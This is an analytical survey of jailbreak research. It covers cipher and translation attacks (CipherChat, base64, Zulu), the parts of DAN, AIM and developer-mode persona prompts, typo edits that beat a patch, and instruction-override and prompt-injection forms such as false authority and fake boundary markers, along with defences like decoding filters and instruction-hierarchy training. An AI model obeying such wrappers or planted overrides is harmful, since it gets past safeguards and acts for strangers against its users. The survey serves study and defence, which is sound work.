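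Instructions matter too. A sentence that names the encoding helps a model that might not recognise it, but also alerts a filter, and may prompt a refusal as it did with Llama. A bare string tests whether the model will recognise the notation and act on the contents unasked. Current test sets still contain such variants. The one in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* includes plain base64, base64 with decoding instructions presented as part of a hacking contest, Morse code and a request for a reply in ROT13. (It also chains encodings together.)

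A judge must decode an encoded reply before deciding whether it contains forbidden content. Wei and colleagues labelled replies by hand, partly because many contained encoding errors. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes safety classifiers and the red teaming used to test them, automates the decoding. One prompt has a language model write instructions for decoding the reply, and another has a model carry them out without adding or correcting anything. Without that restriction, the decoder might complete a garbled egg recipe from its own knowledge, and the attack would be credited with information the target never gave.

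### CipherChat and the cipher that wasn't there

Yuan and colleagues' CipherChat was an early systematic test of ciphers against safety training. Its system prompt assigned the model the role of a cipher expert, explained the cipher and gave three encoded examples of unsafe questions with unsafe answers. The researchers then sent an encoded request and decoded the reply with a program. They tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in English and Chinese on 11 kinds of unsafe request, with GPT-4 as the judge.

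The table shows the English results for requests about crime. "Valid" is the share of 50 sampled replies that human readers found natural and relevant. "Unsafe" is the share of all replies that the judge marked unsafe. A dash means Yuan and colleagues gave no figure because the model produced so few valid replies.

| Cipher (2023) | "Cat" becomes | GPT-3.5 valid | GPT-3.5 unsafe | GPT-4 valid | GPT-4 unsafe |
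|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atbash (reversed alphabet) | Xzg | 0% | – | 24% | – |
| Morse code | -.-. .- - | 0% | – | 86% | 55.3% |
| Caesar, shift of 3 | Fdw | 0% | – | 94% | 73.4% |
| ASCII numbers | 67 97 116 | 48% | 37.2% | 100% | 68.3% |
| SelfCipher | Cat | 100% | 38.2% | 96% | 70.9% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the more powerful model is less safe in cipher. For ASCII numbers, the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 seems to come from how well each model reads the encoding. GPT-3.5 gave unsafe replies to 37.2% of requests but valid replies to only 48%, so roughly three-quarters of its valid replies may have been unsafe. For GPT-4, the same calculation gives about two-thirds. These estimates are rough because the two percentages come from different samples, but they don't suggest that GPT-4 was more willing to comply with requests it understood.

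SelfCipher is unusual because it involves no cipher. The prompt tells the model that the conversation will be in "Cipher Code", but the instructions, examples and request are all in ordinary English. GPT-4 still gave unsafe replies 70.9% of the time. Replacing "Cipher Code" with "English" reduced the rate to 1%, as did removing the role instructions. Removing the unsafe examples reduced it to 3%.

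Yuan and colleagues suggest that the prompt evokes a "secret cipher" inside the model. Their evidence includes a few cipher-like strings that GPT-4 produced under this prompt, but a simpler explanation fits the main result. The role and the examples gave the model a pattern to continue, and the talk of a cipher suggested that its normal habits did not apply. That would make SelfCipher closer to a persona wrapper than to base64. Unreadable letters could not play a part, because the prompt contains no encoded text, but mismatched generalization still could if safety training contained few conversations set up like this one.

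The same ablations show that the success of real ciphers depended on the surrounding prompt. With ASCII numbers and unsafe examples, GPT-4's rate of unsafe replies was 68.3%. The rate fell to 2% with harmless examples, and to 1% with unsafe examples in plain English and no cipher prompt, so the ASCII attack needed both the cipher and the unsafe examples. Morse code depended less on the examples, since 39.7% of replies were unsafe even when the examples were harmless. A success rate reported for the Caesar cipher or ASCII therefore applies to the notation combined with a particular prompt.

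### Translation as an encoding

A language that is rare in the training data can work much like an encoding. For example, a model may know enough Zulu to follow a request but have seen few or no Zulu refusals during safety training. The same three outcomes are possible, and a low success rate may again mean only that the model misunderstood the request.

A filter can decode base64 with a fixed rule, but it has to translate Zulu, and the translation may be wrong. Zulu also has millions of speakers with ordinary questions, so a provider that blocked it would shut people out for using their own language, whereas blocking all base64 would mainly inconvenience programmers.

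*DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared translation with encodings on Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier. The classifier caught about 82% of harmful requests in plain English, 32.7% in Zulu, 4.8% in a Caesar cipher and 2.6% in base64. Translation into Zulu was therefore less effective than either encoding, but it still got about two-thirds of the requests past the classifier.

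### Why filters miss encoded text

A keyword filter that matches the string "Cat" will miss its encoded forms, "Q2F0" in base64 and "Png" in ROT13. Adding encoded forms to the filter's list helps with ROT13, which always encodes a word the same way. But base64 encodes text in groups of three bytes, so the result depends on where the word falls in those groups. For example, a single space in front of "Cat" changes "Q2F0" to "IENhdA==". Lookalike letters also create many variants. A ten-letter word with one substitute for each letter has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, spellings.

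Safety classifiers built from language models can recognise much more, but only if they can read the text. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) sent 100 harmful requests in 19 encodings to two open classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. Neither blocked more than two of the 100 in any true cipher, but both blocked most of the requests in lookalike letters. The classifiers sometimes disagreed. For example, Llama Guard blocked 85 requests in fullwidth letters, the wide forms used alongside Chinese and Japanese characters, while WildGuard blocked none.

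A classifier may pass a harmful encoded request because it could not decode the text, or because it detected the harm internally but still returned a verdict of "safe". To separate these cases, Zhang and colleagues trained a probe on each classifier's internal state to detect harmful content in plain text, then applied it to encoded text. When invisible characters separated the letters, the probe found harmful content in about 8 of 100 requests that Llama Guard nevertheless passed, and in about 7 for WildGuard. More safety training might fix those failures. The probe could not distinguish the two cases for true ciphers, though the models underlying the classifiers could not decode most of the 19 encodings. Even where the probe found harmful content, the classifier may not have been able to use that information in its verdict.

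### Decoding before filtering

If a classifier can't read an encoding, an ordinary program can often decode it first. DecipherGuard does this for Llama Guard. It tries to decode the input as base64, then checks whether the input is in Zulu and, if so, translates it. Otherwise it tries the Caesar shifts until the result looks like English. Llama Guard then classifies the recovered text. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama Guard on examples of the attacks. The complete system caught 98.7% of the harmful requests in base64, 84.9% in the Caesar cipher and 76.3% in Zulu.

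Those figures don't isolate the effect of decoding. Across all ten attacks in the study, Llama Guard alone caught 57.7%. Adding only the decoder raised this to 76.2%, adding only the fine-tuning raised it to 92.3%, and adding both raised it to 94.1%. Only three of the ten attacks used base64, Caesar or Zulu, so if the decoder made no difference to the other seven, its overall gain of 18.6 points amounts to an average of about 62 points on those three. That is a large effect for a component that needs no training. The decoder added little to the fine-tuned classifier, but that classifier was trained on the same ten attacks used in the test, wrapped around many of the same payloads, and Yang and colleagues did not try it on an attack it had never seen.

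Ordinary text can also be valid encoded text, so a decoder must check that its output makes sense. For example, "Cats" is a valid base64 string, but it decodes to three bytes that are not readable text. Harmless encoded messages could also cause false alarms. DecipherGuard blocked only 1.1% of 2,000 harmless requests, but all 2,000 were in plain English.

Decoding a prompt before filtering it works best when the whole message is in a standard notation that the program can reverse. It doesn't help with encodings the program doesn't support, and chained encodings require repeated decoding. Text with its vowels removed, and much leetspeak, can be decoded in more than one way. A split payload, or a code that the user invents and explains in the conversation, can be decoded only by following the user's instructions. Handling all of these would require the safety-capability parity that Wei and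 colleagues called for, with a filter about as capable of interpreting text as the model it protects. Zhang, Feng and colleagues cite a similar theoretical result, that no filter that runs much faster than its model can separate harmful from harmless prompts in every case. If a user requests an encoded reply, the model's answer must also be decoded before it reaches the output classifier.

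## Role-play and persona wrappers: DAN and its descendants

A persona wrapper leaves the request in plain language and surrounds it with a story about who is answering. Hobbyists kept rewriting the DAN prompt, but most versions draw on the same few parts.

### The parts of a DAN prompt

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes a typical DAN prompt and several related prompts. The table gives a harmless equivalent of each main part of a DAN prompt, using the example of Old Tom, who is on a ship whose captain forbids advice on eggs.

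| Part | Old Tom's version | Pressure on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Named character | The model must play Tom, a cook | Refusing would break the role |
| Claimed exemption | The captain's ban does not apply to Tom | The model has a reason to treat its rules as suspended |
| Ban on refusing | Tom never declines a question | Refusing would disobey an instruction |
| Points or threat | Tom has ten biscuits and loses five for each refusal | Refusing has a made-up cost |
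| Opening label | Every answer starts with Tom's name | The reply is in Tom's voice before it reaches the content |
| Double answer | The captain's answer comes first, then Tom's | The model can refuse and comply in one reply |

The ban on refusing and the opening label exploit the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues described. The points system is odder, since no points are actually kept or deducted. If it has an effect, it is presumably because it restates the ban and makes compliance the natural next step of the story. The double answer may help because a model inclined to refuse can do so under the first label, and the format still calls for a second answer.

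Many DAN prompts also tell the character to make something up when it doesn't know the answer. This removes ignorance as a reason to refuse but makes the answers less trustworthy. Shen and colleagues' automatic judge checked only whether a reply answered the question, so an invented answer could count as a success.

### AIM, developer mode and quieter framings

In the AIM template, Niccolò Machiavelli asks the questions and AIM, a character with no morals, answers them. The template's writer says several times that AIM is unethical and ignores the law, forbids it to refuse, and demands detailed replies.

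In a "developer mode" prompt, the writer asks the model to play an unrestricted version of itself. The writer claims that the model's developer once built a special testing mode without the usual policies, and that the model cannot know about it because its training data ends too early. Typically, the writer also asks for two answers and threatens to disable the model. These prompts are long, averaging 934 tokens in the group that Shen and colleagues built around developer mode, compared with 426 in the group around the original DAN.

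Fictional framing relies more on a setting than on a lawless character. One attack in *LJ-Bench* (2026), a test set based on US crime, tells the model to act as a helpful screenwriter for whom any crime plot is possible, and forbids it to refuse. The test set still includes DAN.

Professional framing presents the request as legitimate work. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) wrote four such wrappers in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, set in academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a red-team exercise and the study of historical cases. A professional wrapper can look much like a message from someone who really does that job, so a filter has less to recognise than in a DAN prompt, which openly announces that the rules are off.

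Role-play in the broad sense was the main strategy in the early collections. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) sorted 448 jailbreak prompts from the internet by strategy. In 218 of them, the model had to simulate another AI system or a special mode of itself, and another 141 relied on a character or an imagined scene. Together these make up 80% of the collection.

### Which parts matter

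Yu and colleagues studied the components of AIM because it was the most effective prompt they had found across GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2. They changed one component at a time and tested each version on requests for misinformation. Giving AIM an ordinary name made little difference. Renaming Machiavelli weakened the prompt slightly more, perhaps because his name already suggests indifference to morality. Removing either the descriptions of AIM as immoral or the ban on refusing cut the success rate by almost half. Shortening these passages instead of removing them kept more of the effect, so some of the repetition in such prompts seems to be useful. The success rate counts every reply that was not a refusal, even if it had no useful content, so it measures whether the model engaged with the request, not how much of the requested content it provided.

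Chowdhury and colleagues ran a more complete experiment on their professional wrappers. They divided each wrapper into a persona, a scenario and a suffix containing the task, rules and output instructions, then tested all eight combinations of these parts on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Without the persona, adding the scenario to the suffix raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points, and adding the suffix to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Adding the persona to the combined scenario and suffix raised it by only another 12.4 points.

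Both results fit the view that the character itself contributes less than the permissions and instructions that come with it. This may explain why the two experiments seem to conflict on how much a persona matters, since AIM's description includes the claim that it is free of rules, while the professional personas are respectable people with an assignment. Neither experiment tests the points system or the double answer separately, so their effects are unknown.

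Chowdhury and colleagues also report that their complete wrappers cut refusal rates from 41–99.4% to 0–10.4%. For three of the four models, however, the plain requests included a standard system message and the wrapped ones did not, so the missing message may explain part of the drop. The eight-combination experiment did not have this problem.

To see what happens inside the models, they paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and measured how differently a model represented the two. When a wrapper had overcome a refusal, three models kept 75% to 80% of the original difference at the request itself, but only 9% to 14% where the reply begins. When the model still refused, 26% to 30% remained there. This matches what Chua and colleagues found with DAN.

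Changing the internal state at the start of the reply could restore refusal, so this state influences the outcome. This is not yet a practical remedy, because edits that counteracted the scenario also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and 87.4 points in Gemma-2-9B.

Another defense acts on the persona as well as on refusal. In one test in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), role-play attacks succeeded 79.5% of the time when the researchers only suppressed the persona, 38% when they only strengthened the refusal signal, and 17.5% when they did both. The argument for needing both applies mainly to models that don't use the transformer design behind most chatbots, because in those models the persona signal points away from refusal. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a related method that finds a direction associated with a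 model's default assistant character and corrects the model's internal state whenever it falls too low along that direction.

### The prompts in circulation in 2023

Yu and colleagues studied one prompt closely. Shen and colleagues tried to survey all the jailbreak prompts in circulation. They collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, the chat platform Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets. They classified 1,405 of these as jailbreak prompts, relying mostly on users' tags. Three people checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

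Most of the people who shared the prompts were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 79% did so only once. But 28 accounts continued for more than 100 days, and the most prolific one refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days. From September 2023 onwards, most new jailbreaks appeared on prompt-sharing websites instead of Reddit and Discord.

Shen and colleagues then grouped the prompts by how many edits it would take to turn one into another. This produced 131 "communities", which are families of similar texts and not groups of people. Over 90% of them contained fewer than nine prompts. For the main experiment, the researchers took five prompts from each of the 11 largest families and combined them with questions from 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy restricted:

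13 areas × 30 questions × 5 repetitions × 55 prompts = 107,250 samples

Five of the jailbreak prompts in this set succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two of the six models tested. The oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days.

The averages are harder to interpret, because the policy restricted tailored legal advice and political campaigning as well as malware. GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without a wrapper, including 97% of those on political lobbying. The 55 wrappers raised the overall average to 68.5% but lowered the lobbying figure to about 90%, because some led the model to refuse questions it would otherwise have answered. The results for illegal activity are more informative. GPT-3.5 answered 5.3% of those questions without a wrapper, 51.7% with an average wrapper and all of them with the best one.

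Prompt length was at most weakly related to jailbreak success. Shen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.156, which could easily be chance with 55 prompts. Yu and colleagues found a similar correlation of about 0.21 in their larger collection and concluded that length helps.

### The patch and the typos

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-3.5 on 6 November 2023, and most of the 55 prompts stopped working. Shen and colleagues compared it with two earlier versions, then tried the prompts again after adding random typos to 1%, 5% or 10% of the words.

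| GPT-3.5 version and prompts | No wrapper | Average of 55 prompts | Most effective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023, original wording | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023, original wording | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023, original wording | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |
| November 2023, typos in 1% of words | – | 26.9% | 51.7% |
| November 2023, typos in 5% of words | – | 38.8% | 77.8% |
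| November 2023, typos in 10% of words | – | 27.9% | 85.7% |

After the update, 39 of the 55 prompts (about 71%) had success rates below 10%. The model still answered as many of the plain questions as before, so it had not become stricter about the questions themselves. Either the model or a filter in front of it had learned to reject the wrappers. When Shen and colleagues put harmless questions inside the blocked prompts, the model refused even to add one and one. Claude v1.3 had shown the same side effect with the unicorn question.

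The typos raised the success rates without changing what the prompts asked for, which shows how much this protection depended on the exact text. Adding them required no understanding of the safeguard. Translating the prompts into Chinese and back, or having a language model rephrase them, also raised the success rates. OpenAI never disclosed what it had changed, so the experiment doesn't show whether the protection came from a filter or from further safety training.

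However, the figures for the altered prompts come from more than one attempt. Shen and colleagues counted how many rewrites it took to beat the original prompt, and the average was between seven and ten across all the prompts, but no more than about three for the most effective one. Choosing among several rewrites would raise the scores somewhat even if typos had no effect on average. An attacker can also choose among rewrites, but someone who makes one random change should expect lower scores.

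Even at the typo rate that weakened the patch most, about half of the improvement remained, with an average success rate of 38.8%, compared with 67.1% in June. The average was lower with typos in 10% of the words than in 5%, perhaps because the extra typos made some prompts harder to follow.

Blocking known wording therefore stops people who copy a prompt and give up when it fails, which probably describes many of the accounts that shared only one. It does little against people willing to edit a prompt, and it misses prompts that few people have seen. Among 129 prompts from the smaller families, three still succeeded more than 80% of the time on the November version. A looser match would catch more variants, but Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreak prompts are close in meaning to ordinary requests for role-playing games, so a filter based on meaning could also block harmless role-play.

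### How easily people write new ones

A blocklist would still be effective if new wrappers were hard to write. To find out whether they are, Yu and colleagues asked 92 people to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. Half rated themselves as novices at jailbreaking and half as more expert, and half of each group could use ChatGPT as an assistant. Everyone received an explanation of what a jailbreak is but no examples, and could try as often as they liked.

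Of the 46 novices, 39 began by entering the forbidden request directly, which never worked, but many then found a prompt that did. Some invented a pretext that was not in the researchers' catalogue, in which the user needs the fake story to escape a threat or to learn how to recognise fake news. Everyone who tried this got at least one detailed answer. The experts scored higher overall, but they often imitated prompts they already knew and reused names such as DAN. The novices' prompts were more varied, possibly because they had fewer examples in mind.

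Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference to the best result people achieved. This is only weak evidence that the help was useless, since many people succeeded without it and there was limited room for improvement. Yu and colleagues then automated the process by having a language model revise 766 failed attempts for up to 100 rounds each, which turned 729 of them into successful attacks. Because these attacks are adaptive, they provide little evidence about how well any fixed prompt works, but they show how easily someone could replace a blocked one.

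All of this concerns persuading GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, to write a fake news story, which is a fairly mild request. Getting dangerous technical instructions from a current model would be much harder.

### Persona wrappers after 2024

The famous role-play prompts work less well on newer models. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that the AIM prompt worked on 99% of 160 questions with GPT-3.5 and 62% with GPT-4, but on none with Meta's Llama 3. Llama 3 answered 39% of the same questions without a wrapper, so AIM made it refuse questions it would otherwise have answered.

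Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, found the same reversal in two more recent commercial models. They tried each wrapper on 100 harmful requests and counted a request as a success if any of five attempts worked.

| Model | No wrapper | DAN | Developer mode | AIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 58% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 8% | 9% | 5% |
| Llama 3 | 16% | 57% | 59% | 33% |
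| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 33% | 64% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

On GPT-4o (2024) and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), persona wrappers succeeded less often than direct requests. Luo and Han think this is probably due to safety training against fixed personas, and they dropped the wrappers from the rest of their study. The GPT-3.5 results look more like the effect of a patch against specific templates. AIM, which had worked on nearly every question for Chu and colleagues, almost never worked here, while developer mode still succeeded 64% of the time on the same model.

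AIM never succeeded against Llama 3 in Chu and colleagues' study, but it succeeded on a third of the requests in Luo and Han's. The number of attempts may explain part of the difference, since Chu and colleagues took only the model's single most likely reply to each request, while Luo and Han sampled five. The studies also used different questions and judges. A score of zero from one reply per request is weak evidence that a wrapper has stopped working.

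Refusal suppression, one part of DAN, can still work without the persona. Luo and Han also tested it alone, and it succeeded on 38% of the requests with GPT-4o, compared with 7% for the plain requests and none for DAN. The persona now seems to hinder the attack, presumably because it makes the prompt easy to recognise. On Claude Sonnet 4, refusal suppression succeeded on only 8% of the requests, barely more than the plain requests.

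Role-play as a method has held up better than the prompts written in 2023. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) tested eight open-weight models with published types of attack, and the role-play and templates category had one of the two highest average success rates. The prompts are secret, so outsiders can't tell how closely they resemble DAN. Attackers can also argue for a request without inventing a character. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), this succeeded in 3% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.42% on Fable 5, while static wrappers scored close to zero.

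Across all the attacks Maple and colleagues scored, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.1% without a wrapper to 18.7% with one. The three smallest models accounted for much of this, as their rates rose by an average of about 21 percentage points. Three large models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe replies to the attacks than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may be reacting to the wrapper rather than the request inside it, though the cause could also be real robustness, a failure to understand the altered prompts or errors by the judge. Testing harmless questions in the same wrappers would help distinguish these explanations.

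## Instruction-override strings: "ignore previous instructions"

An instruction override tells the model to disregard instructions it has already received, without the story a persona wrapper uses. People use overrides against a model's safety rules and against applications built on the model, where the payload may be harmless.

### One sequence of text

Suppose a developer instructs a model to summarize whatever page the user supplies. A user asks for a summary of a page about lighthouses. The page's author has added a sentence telling any AI that reads it to write a poem instead. The model receives the developer's instruction, the user's request and the page as a single sequence of tokens. If it replies with a poem, the override has worked.

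Databases have a similar problem called SQL injection. An attacker types a database command into a form that asks for a name, for example, and a careless program passes it to the database, which runs it. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the name as a command. Willison, a software developer who popularised the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, wanted GPT-3 to have the same separation, with one input for instructions and another for data, but he had no idea whether anyone could build it.

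Chat models now use special tokens to mark where each message begins and ends. Developers write system messages, users write user messages, and tool messages carry search results and other retrieved text. But the tokens are part of the same sequence as the text they mark, and the model has only learned from training how to treat them. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that models often gave a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's instructions. They compared the models of the time to a computer that runs every program with full privileges.

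### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

A jailbreak defeats the safety rules a model learned in training, whereas a prompt injection defeats an application's instructions. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) defines injection as corrupting an application's data so that it performs the attacker's injected task instead of its target task. For the summarizer, the target task is the summary and the injected task is the poem.

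Safety training doesn't forbid poems, so it doesn't protect against an injected instruction to write one. Many damaging injections also ask for actions that safety training allows. Forwarding an email is an ordinary task if the user asked for it, but it is theft if the instruction came from a stranger's web page. The model therefore has to consider who gave an instruction as well as what it says.

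The terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" overlap in practice. A user who tells a chatbot to ignore its safety rules and then makes a forbidden request is using an override to attempt a jailbreak. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023), which reports on a public contest, defines jailbreaking so broadly that it would include most injections.

In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the override into the application. In an indirect injection, someone else plants it in a web page, email or document that the model reads while working for the user. Refusing is often the right response when the user is the attacker, but He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, point out that it doesn't solve indirect injection, because the user's request was legitimate. The summarizer should ignore the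 sentence about the poem and still summarize the page.

### The standard forms

Most override strings use one or more of the following devices, shown here as they might appear on the lighthouse page.

| Form | What the page's author adds | Why it might work |
|---|---|---|
| Plain override | An order to drop the summary and write a poem | Later instructions often replace earlier ones |
| False authority | The same order, presented as an urgent notice from the developer | The model has learned to obey developers |
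| Imitation marker | A row of symbols or a heading that seems to end the page and open a new system message | The model relies on markers to tell sources apart |
| Finished task | An invented summary, then a request for a poem | The first task looks complete, so the model moves on to the next |

A plain override cancels the old instruction and gives a new one. *SoK* (2026), a survey of injection techniques, lists these two parts separately. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* likewise distinguishes a bare command from one with an order to ignore everything else. A tester needs to try both versions to learn whether the order to ignore makes the attack more effective.

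Some evidence suggests that the framing matters. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tested four framings, 20 times each, on an agent, a model that can act through tools such as email. A neutral framing succeeded 5 times, a helpful tone 11 times, a claim of authority 12 times and a persona 15 times. With so few attempts, only the difference between the persona and the neutral framing is clearly too large to be chance.

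The finished-task form makes the user's request look already answered. *Goal Hijacking Attack on Large Language Models via Pseudo-Conversation Injection* (2024) reports that doing this with invented conversation turns worked better than existing attacks on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5.

### What the strings achieved in 2022

In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) measured how well such strings worked on GPT-3. They took 35 application prompts from OpenAI's page of examples and attacked each through the user's input. They tried to make the model either print a particular phrase instead of doing its task (goal hijacking) or reveal the application's instructions (prompt leaking).

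| Goal | What varied | Success rate on GPT-3 (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | "Ignore and print", no row of symbols | 43.6% |
| Hijacking | The same with 10 symbols as a false boundary | 58.6% |
| Hijacking | The same with 20 symbols | 56.4% |
| Hijacking | Target phrase is harmless | 70.0% |
| Hijacking | Target phrase is "Kill all humans" | 49.3% |
| Leaking | Ignore the task and print the instructions | 2.9% |
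| Leaking | Ignore the task and spell-check the instructions instead | 23.6% |

The false boundary helped noticeably, but writing the override in capitals did not. For prompt leaking, asking the model to spell-check the instructions worked about eight times as often as asking it to print them, perhaps because these applications normally perform tasks like correcting text.

The strongest attack succeeded 58.6% of the time on text-davinci-002, the most capable of the five GPT-3 models tested, and between 13.8% and 30.5% on the others. Models that are better at following instructions may also be more likely to follow an attacker's. All of these models are long obsolete, and the phrases they printed could do little damage by themselves.

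### What public contests added

Contests have since let thousands of people attack models that can send emails, edit code and make purchases. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded over 62,000 times. The paper reports average success rates of 27.1% for indirect injections and 5.7% for direct ones. These can't be shares of all attempts, since 62,000 successes out of 1.8 million is only about 3.4%, so they are more useful for comparing the two routes. Indirect injection had the higher success rate in every category of violation that included both.

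*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later contest devoted to indirect prompt injection. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were only slightly more robust, if at all.

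Participants could see the conversation so far and knew which action they had to trigger. Few real attackers know that much, and Dziemian and colleagues consider their results an upper limit for single-turn attacks. Participants could also revise their attempts, so the rates do not measure how well a fixed string would work. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026.

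Dziemian and colleagues also assembled 2,679 successful attacks from the contest into a benchmark, which they keep private but will run on request. They published 95 attacks that had worked on an open Qwen model but on none of the closed models. Publishing only these limits the harm, but it also makes a closed model's resistance to the public set weak evidence of its security.

### Training models to rank instructions

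Developers' main response has been the instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by their source. Wallace and colleagues rank system messages highest, then user messages, then text from tools. A model should follow a lower-ranking instruction if it is consistent with the higher-ranking ones. Otherwise, the model should ignore that instruction, or refuse if it can't proceed.

They taught this to GPT-3.5 Turbo with two kinds of examples. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to give the answer it would have given without the lower-ranking instruction. The summarizer would thus learn to produce the summary it would have written if the page had no sentence about a poem.

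Resistance to system-message extraction improved by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks improved by more than 30%, although the training included no jailbreaks. The training also made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests inside jailbreak templates, much as Claude v1.3 had refused the unicorn question.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe OpenAI's current version, which places the application's developer between the system message and the user. They express the rule in terms of sets of acceptable replies. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies and Cᵢ the set that satisfies the instructions of the i-th source, counting down from the system message. Then

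Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets have any reply in common, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

If the developer asks for a summary and the user asks for fewer than 100 words, the acceptable replies are short summaries. A poem in place of a summary isn't acceptable, so the model ignores the page's instruction to write one. But if the page's instruction were to mention the lighthouse's gift shop, many short summaries could include that, and the formula taken literally would let a stranger advertise in the user's summary. Wallace and colleagues had avoided this by treating every instruction in a web page or tool result as a conflict, a blunt solution that they expected to refine.

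Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks with rules that a program can check, such as never revealing a PIN. A second model wrote lower-ranking messages designed to make it break these rules, and revised them after testing them against the current version of GPT-5-Mini. GPT-5-Mini's average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%.

| Test | GPT-5-Mini | After hierarchy training |
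|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal set of fixed injections | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public test that includes injections | 88% | 91% |
| Conflicts between developer and user | 83% | 95% |
| Conflicts between system message and developer | 86% | 86% |

Human attackers, who could revise their attempts, still succeeded on 11.7% of the tasks they tried, down from 36.2%. The training also lowered the win rate of the model's replies against those of an older OpenAI model from 71% to 66%. When Guo and colleagues left out the tasks that penalised needless refusals, the model refused many more harmless requests.

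The trained model was an internal experiment, but OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) confirms that the company trains its models to follow the hierarchy. Other researchers have had models reason explicitly about which instruction ranks higher. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2026) reports gains of about 20 percentage points on tests with conflicting instructions, and attack success rates up to 20 points lower.

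This training strongly encourages the separation that Willison wanted but doesn't guarantee it. It also gives attackers a reason to forge the labels. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), models now give more authority to system and user messages than to tool output, so an attacker who can make retrieved text look like a privileged message gains that authority. In August 2026, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) and Townsend's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) reported that instructions hidden in encrypted web content had got past safeguards in Grok and Gemini.

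### Fixed strings in agent benchmarks

To test agents against injection, researchers need an environment in which the agent can do simulated damage. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four, which imitate an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each has a list of user tasks and a list of injected tasks, and every pairing within an environment is a test case:

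40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 cases

For example, the user might ask for a cheap hotel in London while the attacker wants the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris. The benchmark inserts the attack where a stranger could plausibly have written it, such as in an email. The standard string, called "Important message", instructs the agent to complete the attacker's task before the user's. The string is a fixed wrapper, and only its payload, the attacker's task, changes from case to case.

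A program then checks the environment, for instance to see whether the agent made the Paris booking. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because a successful injection might hijack the judge too. They report how often the attacker's task succeeds and how often the agent completes the user's task with and without an attack. The rate without an attack would be low for a defence that blocks injections by making the agent useless.

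In 2024, attacks succeeded in less than 25% of cases against the best-performing agents, and in 8% when a separate detector screened for injections. More capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weaker models often followed the injection but failed to complete the injected task, much as a model that can't read base64 is safe from requests written in it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that AgentDojo controls for this by also giving agents the injected tasks as ordinary requests, to check whether they can do them.

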